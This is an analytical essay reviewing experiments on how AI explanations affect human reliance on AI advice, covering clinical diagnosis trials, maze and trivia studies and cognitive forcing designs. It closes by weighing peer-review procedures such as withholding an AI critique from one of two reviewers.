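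On average, physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from written reasons. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports this result as clinicians performing best without an explanation. The 8.1-point gap between the two formats could easily be chance, with a plausible range from 20.7 points in favor of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favor of written reasons. Physicians' confidence also appeared to track their accuracy better with written reasons than without AI.

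### Whether expertise protected the physicians

More importantly, physicians' accuracy barely changed when the classifier was wrong, whatever the explanation. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI, Xu explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

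This is plausible, but the physicians had very few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 images that the classifier got wrong, so she would have started with about 0.3 correct diagnoses on them. Measuring a change requires a diagnosis made before seeing the AI's advice, and about half of the physicians made one. If their accuracy on those images was typical, they had about 22 correct diagnoses in total that the advice could have changed, spread over four formats.

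A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have overrelied on it, but her accuracy on that case would have stayed at zero. To detect this, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnoses, as the radiology trial did.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task by giving the physicians' images to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they never gave a right answer on an image the AI got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and it was also lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

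The result is in the expected direction, but the definition makes it hard to interpret. Someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the disease would count as deferential, while someone who knew enough to get one such image right would not. Knowledge would therefore reduce measured deference even if it didn't change how people treated advice. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any AI output.

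### Seeing the advice first

Half of the participants in the dermatology trial diagnosed each image themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The others saw the advice with the image, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two groups by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

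Xu and colleagues found a larger share of deferential participants in most of the groups that saw the advice first. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group with written reasons. Each group had about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of roughly four people, and order had no significant effect in the analysis of all the physician groups.

Descriptions of this result vary in strength. The preprint's abstract states that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI describes clinicians who saw the suggestion first as "noticeably more likely to defer". The data support the more cautious wording in the abstract of the *Nature Medicine* version, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications* list for one of the researchers and states that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

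By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because both good and bad suggestions have more influence on doctors who haven't yet made up their minds.

### Medical students who gave up right answers

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, directly measured what happened to right answers in an experiment with 257 medical students. The students were in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses for each case, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The payment scheme rewarded students for reporting their honest probabilities. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, whether or not students saw its reasons.

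Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, and others saw a probability for each option. Half of each group also saw clinical reasons. The table gives the average final probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis.

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, single diagnosis | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| AI right, probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| AI wrong, single diagnosis | 10.4% | 7.3% |
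| AI wrong, probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

In both formats, the AI's reasons made students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Averaged over the formats, the gain was 6.3 points and the loss 4.9, for a net gain of 3.3 points given how often this AI was right. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper gives several versions. Its introduction gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would make the net gain 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 reported there.

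Designers often recommend probabilities as a way to show that an AI is unsure, and they did help when shown without reasons. When the AI was wrong, students kept more confidence in the correct diagnosis if it showed probabilities (18.2%) than if it named one disease (10.4%). Adding reasons to the probabilities lowered the figure to 11.6%, close to that for a single diagnosis without reasons. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent story makes people forget the uncertainty in the numbers, which seems likely.

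The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from students who were initially right when the AI was wrong. They first gave the correct diagnosis an average of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% when the wrong advice came without reasons and to 21.3% when it came with them, so most of the drop was due to the advice itself.

Some of that change was sensible, since an AI that is right 73% of the time deserves attention. Suppose a student first gives the correct diagnosis a probability *c* and the AI's wrong diagnosis a probability *w*. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four options, each wrong option has a 6.75% chance of being the one it recommends. By Bayes' rule, the student should then give the correct diagnosis

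0.0675*c* / (0.73*w* + 0.0675(1 − *w*))

With *c* at 0.80, *w* can be at most 0.20, and the result is at least 0.27. Students given advice without reasons stayed above this minimum, and those given reasons fell below it. Under this simple model, the advice alone may have moved students by a defensible amount, but the explained advice moved them too far. Recording an independent assessment first, as all the students did, didn't fully protect them.

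The results don't really support the abstract's claim that the harm was worst among uncertain students. The introduction cites a drop of 14.4 points for uncertain students, but in the results that figure comes from students who were already right. The least confident quarter of students lost less from reasons for wrong advice than the two middle quarters did. Skill didn't protect students either, since the quarter with the highest initial accuracy lost 10.0 points from reasons for wrong advice, while the quarter with the lowest lost only 2.6.

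### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues favor expertise as the explanation, and they are probably partly right. An expert can spot a bad reason, but she also has more right answers that she could give up because of one. The best medical students lost the most because they had the most correct answers to lose, while the primary care physicians had almost none. The radiologists better show how experience affects someone who is reasonably good at the task. They rejected most of GPT-4's wrong single diagnoses but still followed about three in ten. The mammogram experiment described earlier, in which wrong suggestions cut very experienced readers' accuracy nearly in half, is further evidence that expertise gives only partial protection.

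The AI was right on roughly 73% to 83% of cases for everyone who saw a single diagnosis, so its accuracy doesn't explain why physicians and lay people responded differently. It does explain why the AI's reasons tended to raise participants' average accuracy even when they made its errors more persuasive. For the medical students, reasons would have lowered average accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 44% of the time.

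The two trials generated their explanations differently. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 produced its diagnosis and step-by-step reasons together, and the prompt that elicited the reasons also improved the diagnosis. In the dermatology trial, GPT-4V had to justify a label it hadn't produced. Its instructions were to be as brief as possible and to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. The radiology trial is therefore closer to testing how to prompt a model, while the dermatology trial is closer to testing how persuasive text affects a reader.

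The doctors also had different opportunities to check the AI's explanations. The radiologists had a written history as well as scans, so they could compare much of the reasoning with the facts of the case. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, without a patient history or physical examination. A remark about an irregular border is hard to verify from a photograph when the irregularity is a matter of opinion. Reviewing a specification or a paper is more like the radiologists' task in this respect, although a reviewer may have to find any number of faults rather than reach a single diagnosis.

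A small change to the radiology trial would settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could prompt GPT-4 to reason step by step in every case, then show half of the radiologists the full reasoning and the other half only the diagnosis. If both groups did equally well, hospitals could have the model reason at length without making doctors read the 189 words. Current models often reason before answering without being asked, so the prompt probably improves accuracy less today than it did for GPT-4, and the effect of the reasoning on the doctor matters more.

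## Experiments that change only the explanation

Several groups have run the kind of comparison that the radiology trial lacked, mostly with students or members of the public, who solved mazes, trivia questions and logic problems. These tasks are very different from reviewing a specification, but they let researchers vary one feature of an explanation at a time and test why explanations sometimes help people notice an error and sometimes make it harder to notice.

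### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one, and that people accept the AI's answer when checking it isn't worth the effort.

A simple version of the idea goes like this. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *V*, and anyone who checks ends up with the right answer at a cost of *c* in effort. Accepting the AI's answer is worth *pV* on average, and checking is worth *V* − *c*, so checking pays only if

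*c* < (1 − *p*)*V*

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worthwhile as long as the effort of checking, *c*, costs less than 10 cents. An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering *c*, but not if checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task from scratch. The same calculation implies that people will check a more accurate AI less. At 98% accuracy, checking is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 1 cent.

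Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about 20% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it considerably reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand. If the published estimate is in log odds, as seems likely from its scale, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 15% of them with it.

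The other experiments varied the explanation and the reward. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

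The researchers had predicted that the path would help in medium mazes too. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, which may be true, but testing that explanation requires a separate measure of effort. Their fifth experiment partly provides one. They estimated how much money an explanation was worth to people, and found that it was worth more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

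### Reasons that a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the more general claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached that answer.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI did better than both in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people using the AI without explanations also did better than both. The split is very neat, but Fok and Weld could see the published results when they classified the experiments, and whether an explanation allows verification is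 partly a matter of judgement.

The difference matters a great deal in document review. Suppose the specification for the medicine refrigerator has 60 requirements, and a model flags the twelfth as inconsistent. It might give this reason (both examples are invented):

> Requirement 12 sounds the alarm after 10 minutes, but requirement 31 sets the delay at 5 minutes.

Or it might give this one:

> Requirement 12 is not consistent. Requirements should agree with one another so that engineers can implement them without conflict.

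Both explanations sound reasonable. The reviewer can check the first by reading requirement 31, and if the model made up the conflict, she will know in a few seconds. The second only restates the standard, so to check it she would have to compare requirement 12 with the other 59, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. If she is in a hurry, she will probably either trust it or ignore it.

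Some verdicts are hard to support with a reason the reader can check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that picks the nearest of three exits and draws the path to it. A reader can see that the path works, but not that it is the shortest, unless the AI also draws the paths to the other two exits. Similarly, a model that judges a specification complete can point to what the specification contains, but the reviewer needs to know what the specification leaves out.

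### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers chose two-answer questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

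| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

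People rated explanations for wrong answers about as highly as explanations for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). When Theta gave a wrong answer, adding an explanation also reduced how often people wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65.3% to 27.6% of the time. In document review, this could keep reviewers from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

Following Theta was not necessarily unreasonable. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate whenever it is more likely to be right than the person is, even if it turns out to be wrong. Most people's own guesses on these questions were less accurate than a coin toss, and nobody had told them how accurate Theta was. An expert reviewer has less reason to defer to an AI, since her role is to find errors that it can't.

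Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but nearly two thirds of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer. A link is more work to check than a highlighted path, because the reader has to find the relevant sentence and work out what it implies.

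Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't.

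This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, about 70% of people accepted an answer when its explanation contained evidence against it. They received a flat payment, so they had little reason to do the division. They may also have read the explanation without thinking to check it.

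### Arguments for and against an answer

Another idea is to have the AI argue against its own answer, so that the reader has objections to consider. Palod and colleagues tested this and three other kinds of explanation in their experiment on difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
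|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full text of the AI's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that arguing both sides is the only format that genuinely helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full reasoning text did this just as well, and those who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

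Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the advantage of arguing both sides over giving the answer alone is seven judgements, which could easily be chance. Arguing both sides is promising, but this experiment leaves it mostly untested.

The result for the full reasoning text is odd, because the text is long and often hard to follow. Its messiness may have helped, since confused reasoning may be a sign that the AI struggled with a problem, and a neat argument written afterwards removes that sign. When people found the text unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly, compared with 86.7% and 55.8% when they found it helpful.

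A larger experiment was less encouraging about showing people arguments for both sides. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated from 1 to 5 how plausible answers to 100 commonsense questions were. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against both the accepted answer and a wrong answer to each question. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people who had read one or both of the arguments about an answer.

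If arguments help people judge answers, they should widen the gap between the ratings of right and wrong ones. The gaps below are differences between the published averages.

| Gap between right and wrong answers | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 1.76 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Questions about general knowledge | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

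Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Arguing for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point, but arguing for a right answer lowered its rating by 0.26 points for social questions and 0.44 for general knowledge. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, readers begin to doubt that it is obvious.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, so the arguments may not account for all of the change. People still rated right answers higher than wrong ones on average. Even so, fluent text changed their judgments on questions where nearly everyone is an expert.

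The two experiments' results may differ because of what the readers already knew. An objection to the AI's answer may teach something to a reader who can't solve a physics problem, but it can only make a reader who already knows the answer less sure. Expert reviewers will be in both positions within the same document, so arguments for both sides might help with the passages they find difficult and create needless doubt about the rest.

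### Persuasive wording

If persuasive text causes overreliance, making it more persuasive should increase overreliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants used a short profile to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

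The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it barely changed. People followed the AI most often when the explanation was neutral, and the extreme style increased reliance less, perhaps because the exaggeration put them off. The proposal-screening experiment suggested that more persuasive reasons produce more agreement, but these results suggest that a plain tone may produce more.

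Stable accuracy can hide overreliance here too. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it more often without becoming more accurate, the rate at which they follow wrong advice must have risen 2.3 times as much as the rate at which they follow right advice. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that wrong advice accounted for much of the extra reliance.

One theory is that explanations help only when they make an AI's answer easier to check. It predicts that explanations would not improve accuracy here, because a student's profile doesn't determine whether the student passes, so no explanation could have let people verify the AI's prediction. But the theory doesn't predict that people would follow the AI more often.

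Varying the style also changed what the explanations claimed, because the extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes a cleaner design for testing experts, which varies only the fluency of the AI's text and keeps the analysis the same, including a planted logical error. The abstract lists expected contributions rather than results, so it isn't evidence that eloquence makes experts careless.

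In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a different control, pairing a prediction with an explanation written for another one. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, served as readers instead of people, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. An earlier study had rated explanations of this kind between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

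The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the experiments. When the models estimated how far off a forecast was, they were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. Their confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. The paper describes the explanations as inflating confidence whatever their content, but the differences are tiny, and the increase with the mismatched explanation was not quite significant.

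The last experiment found a larger effect. The researchers fed the forecasting program false figures for past consumption, too low in winter and too high in summer, which made its forecasts unreliable. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts when given only the data and 15% when also given an explanation. Each explanation accurately described how the program had used the false figures, which apparently made the forecast look reasonable.

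None of this shows how people would react. But having a second model check the first one's review carries a risk, because the first model's explanations may mislead the second model too. Researchers should also test mismatched explanations on human reviewers. If engineers accepted a verdict just as readily when it was paired with the reason for a different requirement, they evidently weren't reading the reasons closely.

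### When explanations helped people catch errors

The clearest evidence that AI explanations can help comes from logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave ten of these questions to 80 science and engineering students, 20 in each of four groups. ChatGPT-5 answered four of the ten incorrectly. "Recovery" in the table means a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

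| | Right advice followed | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This contradicts the idea that explanations always just make people agree with the AI.

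About two thirds of the 24-point gain over the answer alone came from following correct advice, and the rest came from catching errors. With 20 students each seeing four wrong answers, recovery from wrong answers rose from 22 of 80 cases to 38. That is encouraging, but it depends on four questions and a small group whose members might have been better at logic to begin with. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error.

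Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit in visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They tested 100 students, and the AI again gave four wrong answers out of ten. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Those with AI support were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, and adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors.

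In another experiment, 27 students first worked alone on the same kind of puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

One likely reason for the difference is that a logic question and its explanation are both text, so a student can compare each step of the argument with the passage and may notice an error. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to turn the words back into shapes, much like the people who had to trace written directions through a maze. The experiments also used different models, so the explanations for the logic questions may have been better. Pay doesn't explain the difference, because students earned 10 shekels (about $3) for each right answer in both experiments.

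### Applying the results to expert review

The theory that explanations help when they make answers easier to check fits the mazes, which the researchers designed to test it, and fits the trivia sources and visual puzzles fairly well. It fits the logic questions only if the explanations made those answers easier to check, yet Fok and Weld had classed the logic-question explanations from an earlier experiment as unverifiable. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and their students did only somewhat better with them than with the answer alone. Whether an explanation can be checked therefore seems to depend on how it is written and who reads it, as well as on the type of task.

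The account fits less well with results in which explanations increased overreliance. An explanation that takes too much work to check should not change how much people rely on the AI, and the written maze directions did not. But explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's wrong trivia answers. Plausible reasons evidently persuade people as well as changing how much work it takes to check an answer, and when checking is difficult, persuasion is their only effect.

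Making an explanation easy to check isn't enough either, as the false claim about Brazil's population showed. The blue path worked so well because it marked the exact place where the AI had gone wrong. The researchers could draw it because they knew where the walls were. Ordinary software could do something similar for some claims in a document, though not for judgments such as whether 100 milliseconds is fast enough for a sprint coach. It could check that a sentence the model quotes appears in the specification, or that two figures differ, and mark any claim that fails.

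An engineer can check a claim about alarms faster than a student can, and she has more to lose if the alarm fails. Both differences should make her check more often than the participants in these experiments did. But she may have hundreds of claims to check before a deadline, and today's models are right more often than the simulated ones were, so each check is less likely to find an error. The clinical trials also suggest that expertise only partly protects against overreliance.

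The account predicts that explanations will help least with faults the AI has missed. In all of these experiments, people judged a particular answer or prediction, and nobody had to find a fault that the AI had left out. A quoted line can cut the time needed to check a criticism from minutes to seconds, but it doesn't shorten the search for a missing requirement about power cuts.

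## Review procedures meant to limit overreliance

A change in procedure might make reviewers look for faults that even a well-explained AI critique misses. A team can have reviewers write down their own findings before they see the AI's, withhold the AI's critique from some reviewers, show reviewers several differing explanations, or plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers catch.

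Nobody seems to have run the most important test of these procedures, which is to give experts documents with known faults and compare the new procedure with the usual one. Experts assessed documents before seeing AI output at ICLR and in the experiment with Llama 2's verdicts on requirements, but neither study measured whether this order prevented errors. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of lay people choosing ingredients, students solving puzzles and doctors making diagnoses, and from an economist's argument.

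### Writing down one's own findings first

The simplest change is to have the engineer read the refrigerator specification and save a list of its faults before she opens the AI's critique. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people stop and think when they make a decision. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained its suggested substitutes, but it chose the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion at once. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the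 suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines the last three designs under "forcing" and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people also benefited slightly less from correct advice.

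The experiment's three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second pause may work as well as writing down an answer. Across the whole task, including the replacement, forcing reduced overreliance only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The dislike was mild on average and came mainly from people whose answers to a short questionnaire showed that they enjoy demanding thinking. Forcing also helped these people most, cutting the rate at which they followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Expert reviewers probably resemble this group, so the people who benefit most from the procedure may also be the ones who complain about it.

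Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes forcing as more reliable than explanations for one-off decisions, but cites a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing designs didn't reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Answering first also didn't stop medical students from giving up correct diagnoses, and it made no significant difference to accuracy in the dermatology trial.

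Writing findings down may do little to protect the reviewer's final judgement, but it does leave a record. The engineers who reviewed the stopwatch requirements dropped three flaws they had found themselves. If a rule had required them to give a reason for dropping each one, somebody might have asked why the fourth requirement was no longer ambiguous. A stricter rule would send the original list to the document's author, whatever the reviewer thinks after reading the AI's critique. Both rules are guesses based on that one result.

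The main drawback is the extra time, since the reviewer does a full review unaided and then checks the AI's critique. At best, the AI improves the review without shortening it. A reviewer in a hurry can also write a token list to get to the critique. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it would help most. In a specification, those might be the requirements that affect safety. Tufano and colleagues' advice to read the code before the AI's comments also takes extra time.

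### Whether late advice still helps

The research on timing that Spitzer and colleagues cite counts against this order. If suggestions do little to help doctors who already have a hypothesis, a reviewer who has already listed her findings may gain little from the AI's correct criticisms.

The early suggestions in this line of research differ from an AI's verdict because they widen the doctor's search without telling her what the patient has. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, tested software meant to support doctors' first impressions, because these initial hypotheses matter so much for a correct diagnosis. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* describes early support of this kind, in which the doctor enters the patient's main complaint and gets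 a list of possible diagnoses before the consultation goes any further.

A specification reviewer could get similar help from a checklist of questions about what happens if the power fails, a sensor breaks or someone leaves the door open. The team can hand it out before anyone reads the document, since it doesn't reveal what the AI found. Late advice should also be easier to use in document review than in diagnosis, because a reviewer who has found two faults can add a third, while a doctor usually has to replace the first diagnosis with the new one.

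Late advice can change people's minds, as it did in the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues. More confident students were less likely to switch. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by 42%, so a student who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 37% of the time. A team would want its experts to respond this way, as long as their confidence is justified.

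Reviewers might instead anchor on their own first judgement and ignore good advice. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, tested for this in a randomized trial and found no significant evidence of it. They had 108 researchers, nearly all of them PhD students, review the same invented paper on a web page. Half saw its main result as an animated chart, while the other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the result looked much weaker. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and let them revise their scores.

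| Average score | Frozen chart | After the correction | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If the reviewers had anchored, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the group that saw the working chart from the start. Their evaluation scores, which cover how well the evidence supports the conclusions, rose to match that group's. Their overall scores rose by about three quarters of the initial difference, and the remaining 0.13 points could easily be due to chance.

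The trial can't rule out anchoring. It used one paper, and scores varied more than the researchers had expected when they chose the number of participants. The correction was also unusually easy to accept, because nobody could dispute it and the reviewer had done nothing wrong. An AI's criticism is often debatable, and accepting it may require the reviewer to admit missing something. Still, experts can change their minds after committing to a score. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing those of fictitious other reviewers.

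### Keeping one reviewer away from the critique

When two people review a document, the team can give the AI's critique to only one of them. Gans (2026) makes the case for doing this at journals in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*. Human reviews are valuable for what they add to the AI's assessment. If both reviewers miss what the AI misses, the editor can end up with less information, even if each review is better than it would have been without the AI.

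In a hypothetical example, two reviewers working alone each miss a certain flaw 40% of the time. Reading an AI critique cuts each reviewer's miss rate to 30%, but if both read the same critique, they miss the flaw on the same occasions.

| Who sees the critique | Reviewer A misses | Reviewer B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only A | 30% | 40% | 12% |

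Sharing the critique with both reviewers makes each less likely to miss the flaw, but nearly doubles the chance that both miss it. Giving it to only one reviewer is the best of the three policies. This holds even with a better AI, as long as reviewers who share the critique miss the same flaws. If the critique cut a reviewer's miss rate to 10%, sharing it with both would let 10% of such flaws through, while giving it to one would let 4% through.

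In practice the misses would coincide only partly. If each reviewer misses the flaw with probability *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 0.3, sharing the critique is better than giving it to nobody only if ρ is below about 0.33, and better than giving it to one reviewer only if ρ is below about 0.14. No experiment has measured ρ for experts who share an AI critique, but the developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews commented on more of the same lines, which suggests that ρ is above zero.

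One AI critique can still add points that a second person wouldn't. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human reviewer's report, about the same as another human did (25.8%). The AI therefore differs from a given reviewer about as much as a colleague does, and the benefit shrinks only when its critique starts to influence the colleague's review too.

The policy also helps editors catch false criticisms. A false criticism looks confirmed when two reviewers repeat it, but if only the reviewer who saw the critique raises it, the editor has a reason to check it.

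But the reviewer without the critique may miss things it would have caught, and has to work without a tool she may like. She also has to submit her review before reading her colleague's, or she can pick up the AI's mistakes from it.

It is hard to make sure that a reviewer asked to work without AI really does. Bhargava, Loupos and colleagues, in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, argue that journals can't keep AI out of peer review. Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, describes receiving five reports on one paper and suspecting that an AI had written one. A detection program flagged that report and two others, one as entirely AI-written and one as partly. Such programs can be wrong, and they also flag reports by reviewers who only had an AI write up their own notes. Still, an editor who counted those reports as five independent opinions was probably mistaken.

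Gans argues that where reviewers already use AI privately, an official assessment may help by taking over some of the work they would have given to tools that make similar errors. Giving it to only one reviewer may still be the best choice. He also points out that if reviewers know in advance which issues an assessment will cover, it can change their review before they read it. An engineer who knows that the AI will look for contradictory figures may stop comparing figures herself. This would also weaken the rule that reviewers must write down their own findings first.

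Journals could test these policies by randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how much reviewers disagree. Gans notes that this doesn't require knowing how good each manuscript is. Reviewers might disagree less because they rely on the same assessment or because they both become more accurate. Including some manuscripts with known faults would help separate the two causes. A conference that uses AI reviews, as AAAI-26 did, could easily withhold the AI review from one randomly chosen reviewer per paper.

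### Several explanations that differ

A team could show the reviewer two or more explanations instead of a single one to accept or reject. For example, it could prompt one model to review a hospital's refrigerator specification as a tester and another to review it as the hospital's pharmacist. If the alarm requirement appears sound in the tester review but the pharmacist review includes a question about power cuts, the reviewer knows to examine that requirement more closely.

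Little direct evidence shows that seeing several kinds of explanation helps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* argues that highlighted words in the input, reasons in ordinary prose and step-by-step reasoning complement each other. But each participant in its fact-checking user study worked with only one kind, so the study can't show whether seeing several helps.

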